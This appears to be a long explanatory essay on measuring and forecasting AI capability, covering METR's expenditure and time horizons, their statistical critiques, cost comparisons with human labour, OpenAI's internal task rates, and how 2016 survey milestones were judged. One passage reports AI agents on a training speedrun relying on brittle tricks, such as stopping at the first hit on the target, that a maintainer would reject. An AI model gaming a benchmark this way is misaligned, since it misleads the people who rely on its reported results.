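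To estimate $c$, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. They recalled about 142 hours of work for a combined gain of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. Claude's estimates for the six records were lower overall than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied Claude's estimates by 1.58, giving around 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

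Six AI models then worked on the code on their own, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the model's tokens and the use of 32 graphics processors. METR reran the agents' solutions many times because training times vary, and an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster only by chance. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave them horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons from about $600 to $3,300.

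Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. By that point it had made the code about 1.3% faster, the same gain as $3,300 of human labour would produce. It finished with a gain of about 1.5%, but METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have achieved 4%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and finished with a gain of about 1%. METR estimates that people put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun in total, so agents working alone had made little difference to it.

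Running the agent three times, for $3,300 each, won't produce three separate gains if the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, because the second run will mostly find ones that the first run already used. METR compares this to picking apples, where someone who can reach only the low branches gets little from a second visit to the same tree. The same limit applies when a model makes ten attempts at a problem it can never solve.

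The horizon can also exceed the amount that a sensible manager would spend on the agent. For example, a hypothetical agent might gain 1% for its first $500 and another 0.2% for the next $2,500. If human labour costs $2,500 per 1%, the agent's horizon is $3,000. But the manager should stop the agent at $500 and spend the next $2,500 on people, who would gain another 1%. The agent would then have saved $2,000, because the first 1% would have cost $2,500 with human labour. METR discusses this saving as an alternative measure and considers it closer to the agent's economic value, but harder to estimate and explain.

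### How much the result depends on the price of human work

METR calls its figure for human labour highly uncertain. The figure leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor mentioned spending on background thinking and conversation over the year, spread across 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for direct work, so counting it would roughly double the cost of human progress. The estimate also leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and the contributors' spending on computing, which was only about $300 per record.

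METR recalculated the two leading models' horizons with a lower and a higher price for a 1% gain:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that budget | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Each gain is the horizon divided by the human cost. METR expected the gains to stay fairly stable when the price of human work changes, even if the horizons move a lot. They do between $2,500 and $10,000, where the agents have almost stopped improving, but between $1,000 and $2,500 Opus 4.8's gain changes elevenfold and the two models' ranking reverses. The $14,400 horizon is more than a run was allowed to spend, so it presumably assumes that the agent's gain would have stayed the same.

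If the true cost is about $5,000, as the contributor's background thinking suggests, Opus 4.8's horizon would be around $7,000. If people can find improvements for $1,000, the horizon would barely cover an hour of an engineer's time. "A few thousand dollars" is a fair summary of METR's result, but that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Some of METR's choices made the agents look worse than they might have. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup encouraged waste by giving the agents constant access to so many processors. But it doubts that a thriftier setup would lengthen the horizons much, because they depend mainly on how large a gain the agent finds. If human labour costs $2,500 for each 1% gain, an agent that never gets beyond 1.5% can't have a horizon above $3,750, even if it reaches that gain for almost nothing.

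Other choices made the agents look better. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, mostly because the rest relied on brittle tricks such as stopping as soon as the model first reached the target. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's improved data loading but described the agents' changes overall as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Counting only acceptable changes would limit the two horizons to about $2,250 and $1,250, respectively.

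Previous exposure can distort the result in either direction. METR discarded earlier runs that began from a 2024 record because the models seemed to know some of the later improvements. The 2026 starting point avoided that problem but included some work by other agents, which probably left fewer easy gains. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows whether the companies trained their models on the speedrun.

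The method suits problems where progress comes in small, regular steps. When progress comes from a rare breakthrough after months of work, both curves are hard to measure. The method also tests agents working alone, although people usually work with them. METR cautions that people and agents together can do better than either alone, but can also do worse than people alone, as happened in at least one of its own studies. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test omitted three newer models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Models newer than those tested are already in use, so the dollar figures describe an earlier generation.

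An agent could eventually improve so much that its curve never falls below the human one, and it would then have no expenditure horizon. METR says that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many companies' definitions of automated AI research. Having no expenditure horizon on a given problem would be an unusually demanding milestone, because no increase in the budget would let humans outperform the agent.

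### Whether rising costs flatter the time-horizon trend

METR is better known for its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this trend could mislead people about what AI can do at a reasonable price. METR reports the best performance it can get from each model regardless of cost, and developers may be achieving longer horizons partly by spending more on each task.

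A person costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, so AI's growing bills don't by themselves prove that it is becoming less competitive. Ord therefore calculated an hourly rate by dividing the cost of an AI's attempt at a task by the time the task takes a person. If the horizon and the cost both triple in a year, the rate stays the same and the AI is as competitive as before. It becomes less competitive only if cost grows faster than the horizon.

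METR hadn't published the hourly rates Ord needed, and he couldn't use its total spending on each model because METR often keeps a model running long after its performance stops improving. He instead read the rates from a METR chart of performance against cost. On that chart, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. The AI models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their cheapest points, but their rates rose steeply near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost about $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. A 90-minute task would therefore cost about $525 with o3, which would fail half the time, and $180 with an engineer.

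Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this moderate evidence that the rates were rising and that practical uses would fall further behind the headline trend. But he had only a handful of models and did not plot the rates against release dates. The most alarming figures depend on the OpenAI models, whose costs METR had estimated from an older model's price. Ord suspected those estimates were several times too high.

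A 2026 analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that using AI costs about 3% as much as using a human for tasks at the 50% horizon. That would be $3.60 for each hour of work by an engineer paid $120 an hour. If the cost is doubled because half the attempts fail, it is still only about 6%.

The two analyses partly answer different questions. Ord asked whether AI's cost relative to a person's rises as horizons lengthen. Redwood's 3% is the size of that ratio, and alone it can't show whether the ratio is rising. A rise from 0.3% to 3%, for example, would support Ord's worry about the trend but still leave AI very cheap. The ratio would have to rise another 33-fold, or about five doublings, before the AI cost as much as the person.

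For tasks at the edge of leading models' ability, Ord's figures put the cost of o3 and GPT-5 at or above the human price, while Redwood's figure is far below it. The doubtful OpenAI prices explain some of the difference. The rest could come from newer models and from where on the curve each analysis measures cost, since the last few minutes of a model's horizon can cost more than all the rest. The lower figure is the better guide to current models, but Ord's point about METR's method still stands. A forecast that extrapolates the best performance at any price estimates when AI will be able to do a task, which may be before using it for that task is affordable.

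The 3% cost is consistent with the speedrun result, where people became better value than the agent after a few thousand dollars. The time horizon measures whether an agent can finish a task, while the speedrun measures how much further it can improve something that people have already worked on for two years. An agent can do the work it is capable of extremely cheaply and still not benefit from a larger budget.

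Checking an AI's work can also cost more than running the AI. Suppose an engineer needs a tenth of the original task time to check each attempt, and the AI needs two attempts on average. The two attempts then cost 6% of the human price, and checking them costs 20%. A spending limit that covers only tokens would leave out the checking, which is most of the total cost.

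## Setting the task length and the success rate

A spending limit doesn't specify how big a task the machine has to manage. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo built task length into a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. Ngo's *t-AGI* is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*, such as a minute or a month, for each task. People can then ask what the longest *t* is at which a system qualifies, instead of arguing about whether it is AGI.

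*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a month as 167 working hours, since people can't work around the clock. It cites Ngo's view that a one-month AGI would necessarily outdo people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries.

Nobody has measured t-AGI directly, because that would take a fair sample of all cognitive tasks and experts in each. RE-Bench does something similar for AI research engineering alone, comparing agents with experts over different lengths of time. METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced, follows Ngo in sorting tasks by how long they take humans. Unlike t-AGI, it uses mostly software tasks and requires the AI to complete them, not to do them better than most experts.

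### Timing people first

The first version of METR's test had 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. The longest take up to 30 hours.

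METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, while an ordinary average would give two and a half.

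An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Some tasks have a continuous score, and for these METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$. Each agent has two fitted numbers, $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls around that point. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with logarithms.

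All of these hours measure how long a task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may run for far less than five hours. A task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

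### Five hours or 27 minutes

The curve also gives horizons for stricter *reliability levels*, the success rates a definition requires. METR originally put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. A forecast that AI would handle an hour of software work by the end of 2025 was therefore correct at 50% reliability but not at 80%.

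GPT-5, released three months earlier, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. Two points are enough to fix each model's curve, so the equation gives the horizons at other levels too:

| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (METR) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% (METR) | 27 minutes | 25 minutes |
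| 90% (from the curve) | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 95% (from the curve) | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% (from the curve) | 7 seconds | 30 seconds |

Opus 4.5 can handle tasks twice as long as GPT-5 can at a 50% success rate. The two are almost level at 80%, and GPT-5 is ahead at success rates above about 82%.

That reversal is probably an artifact of how the curves were fitted. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared METR's method with one that gives every AI the same slope, $\beta$, so that the curves never cross. The shared-slope method predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in their original group of models, and that the doubling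 times at the two levels were nearly the same, 204 and 207 days.

The bottom rows of the table are even less reliable than the reversal. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the measurement. If the scoring program rejects every answer on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent scores only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon is zero.

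The success rate to require depends on how serious a failure would be. Someone who can check the result quickly and start again can get a lot of use out of an agent that succeeds half the time, and Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out that a 50% success rate on one-month tasks would be enough to transform society. A company that wants to leave an agent alone with its customers' data would want a success rate of 99% or higher, but nobody has good measurements at that level.

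Small error rates add up when an agent bases each step on its own earlier answers. An agent that has a 97% chance of getting each step right and can't notice its mistakes would get through 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time. Agents can complete long tasks only because they can often notice mistakes and go back. Kwa and colleagues list a better ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons horizons have grown.

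By early 2026 the 80% horizon had reached about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview, close to the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 a few months before. While horizons have grown this fast, requiring 80% success instead of 50% has delayed reaching a given task length by only a few months.

### Always, never and sometimes

If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, its success rate averages about 50% across two-hour tasks but can be much higher or lower on any one of them. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

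Nguyen and Fithian also found, across 26 AIs, that repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail. This happened in 83% of the sets of attempts, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were independent and its chance of success depended only on the task's length. This pattern makes the best-of-k formula too optimistic.

Tasks of the same length can differ in how hard they are for an agent, which also explains why the 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon. If an agent had the same chance of going wrong in each minute's worth of human work, and all tasks were otherwise alike, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. The measured ratios are between four and eleven, so length can't be all that matters. An agent that can do some ten-hour tasks still fails some 20-minute ones. An employer can rely on an agent for tasks far longer than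 its 80% horizon, but only if the employer knows which kinds of work it always gets right.

### Longer tasks and tasks without an answer key

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the leading models. METR had already expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Opus 4.5's horizon on the expanded set was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. A stronger model fails on very few of the tasks, so the task length at which its success rate drops to 50% is even more uncertain.

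In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on new, harder tasks. On tasks whose answers can be checked, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubled about every 3.6 months.

METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement, and the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. According to the article, this is because developers train models by rewarding correct answers. That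 works for code and mathematics but is much harder for something like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

A milestone such as "AI completes tasks that take people three working days" was met in November 2026 for checkable software tasks at a 50% success rate, but not for designing a useful test, even though an expert might do that in less time. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on the hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness may not last.

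Measuring longer horizons is expensive because people have to do the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Even before the latest update, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its expanded set and used estimates for the others.

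### Errors in the human times

A time horizon depends on how long tasks take humans as much as on what the AI does, so errors in the human times cause errors in the horizon. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* recalculated the horizons, treating each task's human time as uncertain.

One problem is that METR averages only the successful attempts. In the original data, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at tasks from its two main sets succeeded. If six people try a task, and two finish in five and six hours while four give up after eight, METR's rule makes it a task of about five and a half hours, although most people would need more than eight. Taking the failures into account makes the human times longer, and since the AI's results stay the same, its horizon gets longer too. ErnestScribbler found that this raised horizons by 28% to 47%. For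 Opus 4.5, that would mean about seven or eight hours instead of 5 hours 20 minutes.

The second problem is that the people may have been unusually fast or slow. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from 2 hours 20 minutes to about 12 hours.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the number of doublings between two models is unchanged. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can affect the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests one that the public data can't rule out: METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Suppose that, as a result, tasks measured at eight hours should have been measured at sixteen,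 while ten-minute tasks were measured correctly. Going from a ten-minute to an eight-hour measured horizon would then take 6.6 doublings instead of the apparent 5.6, so the true doubling time would be about 15% shorter than the measured one.

The choice of tasks has affected the trend more than the human times have. When METR switched from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two calculations didn't use exactly the same models.

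### Contractors and maintainers

A larger uncertainty comes from METR's choice of people to time. Its contractors were skilled but new to each project. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

If the same ratio held for the whole test, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in contractors' time would be between 16 minutes and an hour in maintainers' time. The agents' success rates on those changes were about what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as what a new hire could do in two hours.

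The right group to use depends on the decision. A company choosing between an agent and an outside freelancer should use the contractors' times, and a company wondering if it still needs its senior engineers should use the maintainers'. A forecast that mentions an "eight-hour task" without saying which group would take eight hours leaves room for much more disagreement than all the statistical corrections combined.

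### Ten times as long, ten times as hard?

Horizons appear on a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. METR assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, which Nguyen and Fithian replaced with a flexible curve fitted to the results of all 26 AIs.

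The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Longer tasks in that flat section are hardly any harder for AIs, so an AI that can do the 3-minute tasks can do most of the 30-minute ones. Going from 30-minute to 300-minute tasks takes far more improvement.

The flat stretch matters most for models whose horizons lie within it, such as GPT-4. When METR changed its tasks, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the model's abilities had not changed. Tasks of 4 and 15 minutes are about equally difficult in this range, so a slightly different mix of tasks could plausibly cause such a drop. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates for models in this range fall outside METR's original confidence intervals.

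They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They used their own model to estimate each AI's underlying ability and plotted it without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's original chart. METR's straight line had smoothed over the flat stretch, so its chart may be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of time horizons in the strict sense.

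Recent models have horizons well past 30 minutes, so the flat stretch no longer affects the latest figures. But longer tasks could have another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the relationship should stay straight beyond 30 hours. If it doesn't, an increase in the horizon from 30 hours to 100 might reflect only a small improvement. Other kinds of task may have no such relationship. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, the time humans took was a poor predictor of which ones the AI would get right.

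### OpenAI's 46%

OpenAI published much less impressive results in the same month as METR's 27-hour figure. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's coding agents were completing 46% of the company's internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

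These rates fit a logistic curve like METR's. The table treats each group of tasks as if they all had the length in the middle of the range (on a logarithmic scale) and works out rough horizons from the two rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
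| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

An implied horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Both figures can be right, since the difference between contractors and maintainers could account for the whole gap. If OpenAI's hours are those of a researcher who already knows the code, then dividing METR's figure by 5 to 18 gives about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a program that checks for success, while a researcher's request may be vague, depend on an earlier conversation, or turn out to be impossible. OpenAI's success rates varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing code for running models.

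With rates so far apart, the average depends heavily on what the researchers ask for. If half the requests were for monitoring and half for the hardest kind of code, the average would be 52%. If researchers came to trust the agents more and made 70% of their requests for the hard code, the average would drop to 41%, even though the agents hadn't changed. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If they have moved on to harder ones, the agents have improved by more than the rise from 23% to 46% suggests.

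### Three critics

The best-known objections to the time horizon concern what people infer from it. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR itself has listed many of the tasks' shortcomings. All the tasks are scored automatically, none involves dealing with other agents, few require economising on a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes.

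METR tested whether this matters by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This answers part of Witkin's objection, because the trend isn't just a product of the tidiest tasks. But even METR's messiest tasks are tidier than most jobs, so the test can't show that the same trend holds in those jobs.

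METR has since published evidence that supports Witkin. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic tests. An agent that passes the tests half the time may therefore produce acceptable work only about a quarter of the time. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

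Witkin goes too far in saying that it is hard to find anything of substance in the measure. The horizon predicts fairly well which of the software tasks an AI will complete, and its growth appears under every reasonable way of treating the human times. OpenAI's records of real work also show rapid improvement over seven months. The sample of people is small, but the reanalysis suggests that a biased sample would change the horizons by a factor of two or three and would barely change the doubling time.

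The psychologist Gary Marcus makes the more basic objection that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. He is right about METR's videos and the 2-to-30-minute range, and the very uneven success rates inside OpenAI fit his view. Across the software tasks as a whole, though, human time predicts success well. His objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a horizon on a new kind of work until someone has checked it. METR seems to accept this, since it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

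Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside the companies. He puts the 80% success horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He then estimates what METR's measure would give for the same models, based on their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and finds those estimates 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. He also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict.

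Forecasters expected a gap, since METR's contractors are slower than insiders, but Naam points out that they expected at most a factor of ten. If the contractors account for a factor of 5 to 18, something else, most obviously messier work, has to account for the remaining factor of about 2 to 7 at OpenAI. The estimates from Epoch AI's index could also be inaccurate, because they don't come from testing the models on METR's tasks.

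His claim about slow growth depends on the reliability level. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures, the 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter between March and October, but the 50% horizon became 2.6 times as long, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months, but not dramatically. The 80% figures here are also extrapolated far beyond the data, so they are much less certain than the 50% ones.

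An 80% horizon is a harsh measure of real work for the same reason that METR avoids 99% on its own tasks. If 15% of requests can't succeed because they are contradictory or the tools are broken, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It could improve a great deal at difficult work while its 80% horizon barely changed. Naam is right to adjust for this, but his result depends on how many impossible requests he assumes, and nobody outside the company can count them.

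His figures are still the best available estimate of how long a task a researcher at an AI company can hand to AI and expect to get back done. In the autumn of 2026, that was a task that would take the researcher about 15 minutes. METR's 27 hours is the better figure for how difficult a well-specified programming task AI can solve. A forecast that uses METR's figure for the work researchers can hand over will be years too early if real work stays as messy as it is now, or a few doublings too early if the gap between the two figures comes mostly from contractors' slower times.

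## Writing the rule and judging the result

Forecasters have to put every choice described so far into a written rule, and someone then has to apply that rule to a result its writer didn't foresee. Katja Grace and Patrick Levermore each judged whether an Atari milestone from the 2016 expert survey had been met, and they came to opposite conclusions.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the full wording of the Atari milestone: "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge." Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. At the end of March 2020, DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. Within days, Grace (2020)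 concluded in *Atari early* that the task was more likely than not already feasible, but in February 2023 Levermore marked it as unmet.

### Four questions about Agent57

Grace considered each part of the wording separately, starting with whether Agent57 had outperformed professional game testers. A professional tester set the baseline for 49 of the games, and Grace assumed the baseline scores for the other eight met a similar standard.

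She also thought the program used no game-specific knowledge, at least under the likely meanings of that phrase, though she said she didn't know much about the technical details. The phrase more likely refers to knowledge that programmers build in than to what a program learns from each game, because the survey question cites the DQN paper as background, and DeepMind trained DQN separately on each game. A strict judge could still count what Agent57 learns in training as game-specific knowledge, since it has to retrain for each new game, as MIT Technology Review pointed out.

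The word "all" was the hardest part, because the Atari 2600 console alone has hundreds of games. Researchers had picked 50 of the 57 benchmark games at random from 123 that had their own Wikipedia page, a single-player mode and a few other features. Grace reasoned that a lab whose program beat the tester on a random sample could probably extend it to the other games within a year.

Success on a random sample of games is good evidence of success on most games, but weaker evidence of success on all of them. If Agent57 would have failed on five of the 123, the sample had a 7% chance of missing all five. Researchers had also spent about eight years improving their programs on these games, so other games might have been harder. Grace considered this but doubted that closing the gap would take more than a year.

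Finally, she asked whether anything else was wrong with the result. She knew of nothing, but suggested waiting a few weeks to see whether any problems came up. Agent57's longer playing time would have been worth raising.

### How "all" and "feasible" combine

Levermore's verdict probably comes from how he read "feasible". He counted a task only if a lab had publicly achieved it, while Grace asked what a lab could do. That difference matters only if "all Atari games" means more than the benchmark:

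| | A lab could do it within a year | A lab has publicly done it |
|---|---|---|
| The 57 benchmark games | Met by March 2020 | Met in March 2020 |
| Every Atari 2600 game | Probably met by April 2020 (Grace) | Not met by February 2023 (probably Levermore's reading) |

The survey's next question suggests that "all" means all the games in the benchmark. According to that question, DQN outperformed professional testers on 47% of games. DeepMind had tested it on only 49 games, so "games" there means the benchmark. On that reading, the milestone was met in 2020 under either meaning of "feasible".

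Grace's verdict is therefore better for scoring the survey's respondents. Levermore's approach is easier for an outsider to check, but it misses feasible tasks that no lab has attempted. In a discussion of his results, he guessed that if top labs had attempted four of his unmet milestones a year earlier, there was a 40–50% chance they would have achieved two of them. The four included Angry Birds and folding laundry.

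Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same survey and also marked the Atari milestone as unmet, but his table describes it as beating "the best human Atari players", a far stricter test than beating professional testers. He also summarizes the laundry milestone as folding as well as the best humans, when the survey required the speed and quality of the median clothing-store employee. Someone who judges from his summaries may be judging a different milestone from the one in the survey.

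Judging a forecast by its exact wording can produce a verdict that the forecaster finds misleading. At the start of 2017, the policy researcher Miles Brundage gave an 80% chance that the best median Atari score would be between 300% and 500% of the human baseline by the end of the year. A program called Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier programs, and the best score with resources comparable to theirs was 223%. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored this and two similar forecasts as true because he hadn't mentioned computing power, but he also reported the problem. He was stricter about Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard Atari game. One run of a 2016 program had already passed his threshold of 120%, but other runs of the same program hadn't, and he counted the forecast as false because researchers usually report averages.

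### What one verdict does to a track record

Levermore's count of 10 milestones met out of 32 was close to the nine or so that the experts' probabilities implied. To measure their accuracy milestone by milestone, he used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average.

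After Levermore first published his results, he changed two verdicts in response to readers' comments, which raised the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. He changed the StarCraft milestone from met to unmet because he decided that "the best human players" should mean the very best, whom AlphaStar had not convincingly beaten. He changed another milestone to met because he decided that ChatGPT could explain a machine's moves in a game well enough.

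The StarCraft change did not affect the score. Levermore's method gives that forecast a probability of 50%, which contributes 0.25 whether the event happens or not. The experts had given only 10% to the milestone about explaining moves, so its contribution rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, that rise accounts for the entire 0.025 increase in the score.

Two other disputed verdicts would have the same effect, because the method also assigns 10% to each of them:

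| Verdicts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As first published | 0.19 |
| After the two changes | 0.21 |
| Atari also met, as Grace judged | 0.24 |
| High-school essay also met, as Alexander judged | 0.26 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.25 |

So two defensible changes take the experts from somewhat better than always forecasting 50% to slightly worse. Levermore's own interval of 7 to 15 milestones met allows for much larger changes. If all the doubtful milestones had 10% forecasts, the score could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.34.

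Some of this harshness comes from his rounding. When the experts gave a 10% chance at five years and 50% at ten, he used 10% for five and a half years, although their estimate for that point must have been a little higher. He acknowledged that this unfairly penalised them.

His comparisons are more reliable than the score itself. If every forecast had been 1.5 times sooner, the experts would have scored 0.29, and if every forecast had been 1.5 times later, 0.26 or 0.27. When he counted the essay as met, the experts' score worsened to 0.24, but both shifted versions then scored 0.29. It's fair to conclude that the experts weren't badly biased towards early or late dates, but the evidence that they had much skill on individual milestones is weak.

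### Thin evidence behind firm verdicts

The essay milestone required a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore marked it as unmet because he had found no case of a fully machine-written essay getting a high mark. He cited a teacher who had called two of ChatGPT's history essays below average. A reader who commented on a forum copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, had ChatGPT write an essay on the survey's own example, whaling and the industrial revolution. A history teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not quite a high mark. Levermore later listed the milestone as met by January 2024.

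Other verdicts rested on equally small samples. To judge whether AI could translate as well as a fluent amateur, Levermore asked three bilingual people, who all thought they translated better than AI. For the milestone on explaining moves, he played Scrabble against ChatGPT, then asked it to imagine watching Agent57 play for ten seconds and explain what it was doing. The explanation was clear, although the play it described was imaginary. That may be enough, because the survey required only that the explanation "feels concise and complete to a layman", not that it be true.

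A different problem arose with a milestone about writing a simple sorting program, in which the system is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples. OpenAI's Codex could write such a program, but the large amount of public code it was trained on surely included one. Levermore took "given" to refer to what the system receives when someone uses it, and counted the milestone as met. A researcher at AI Impacts initially disagreed. If "given" also covers training data, no model trained on the internet could qualify.

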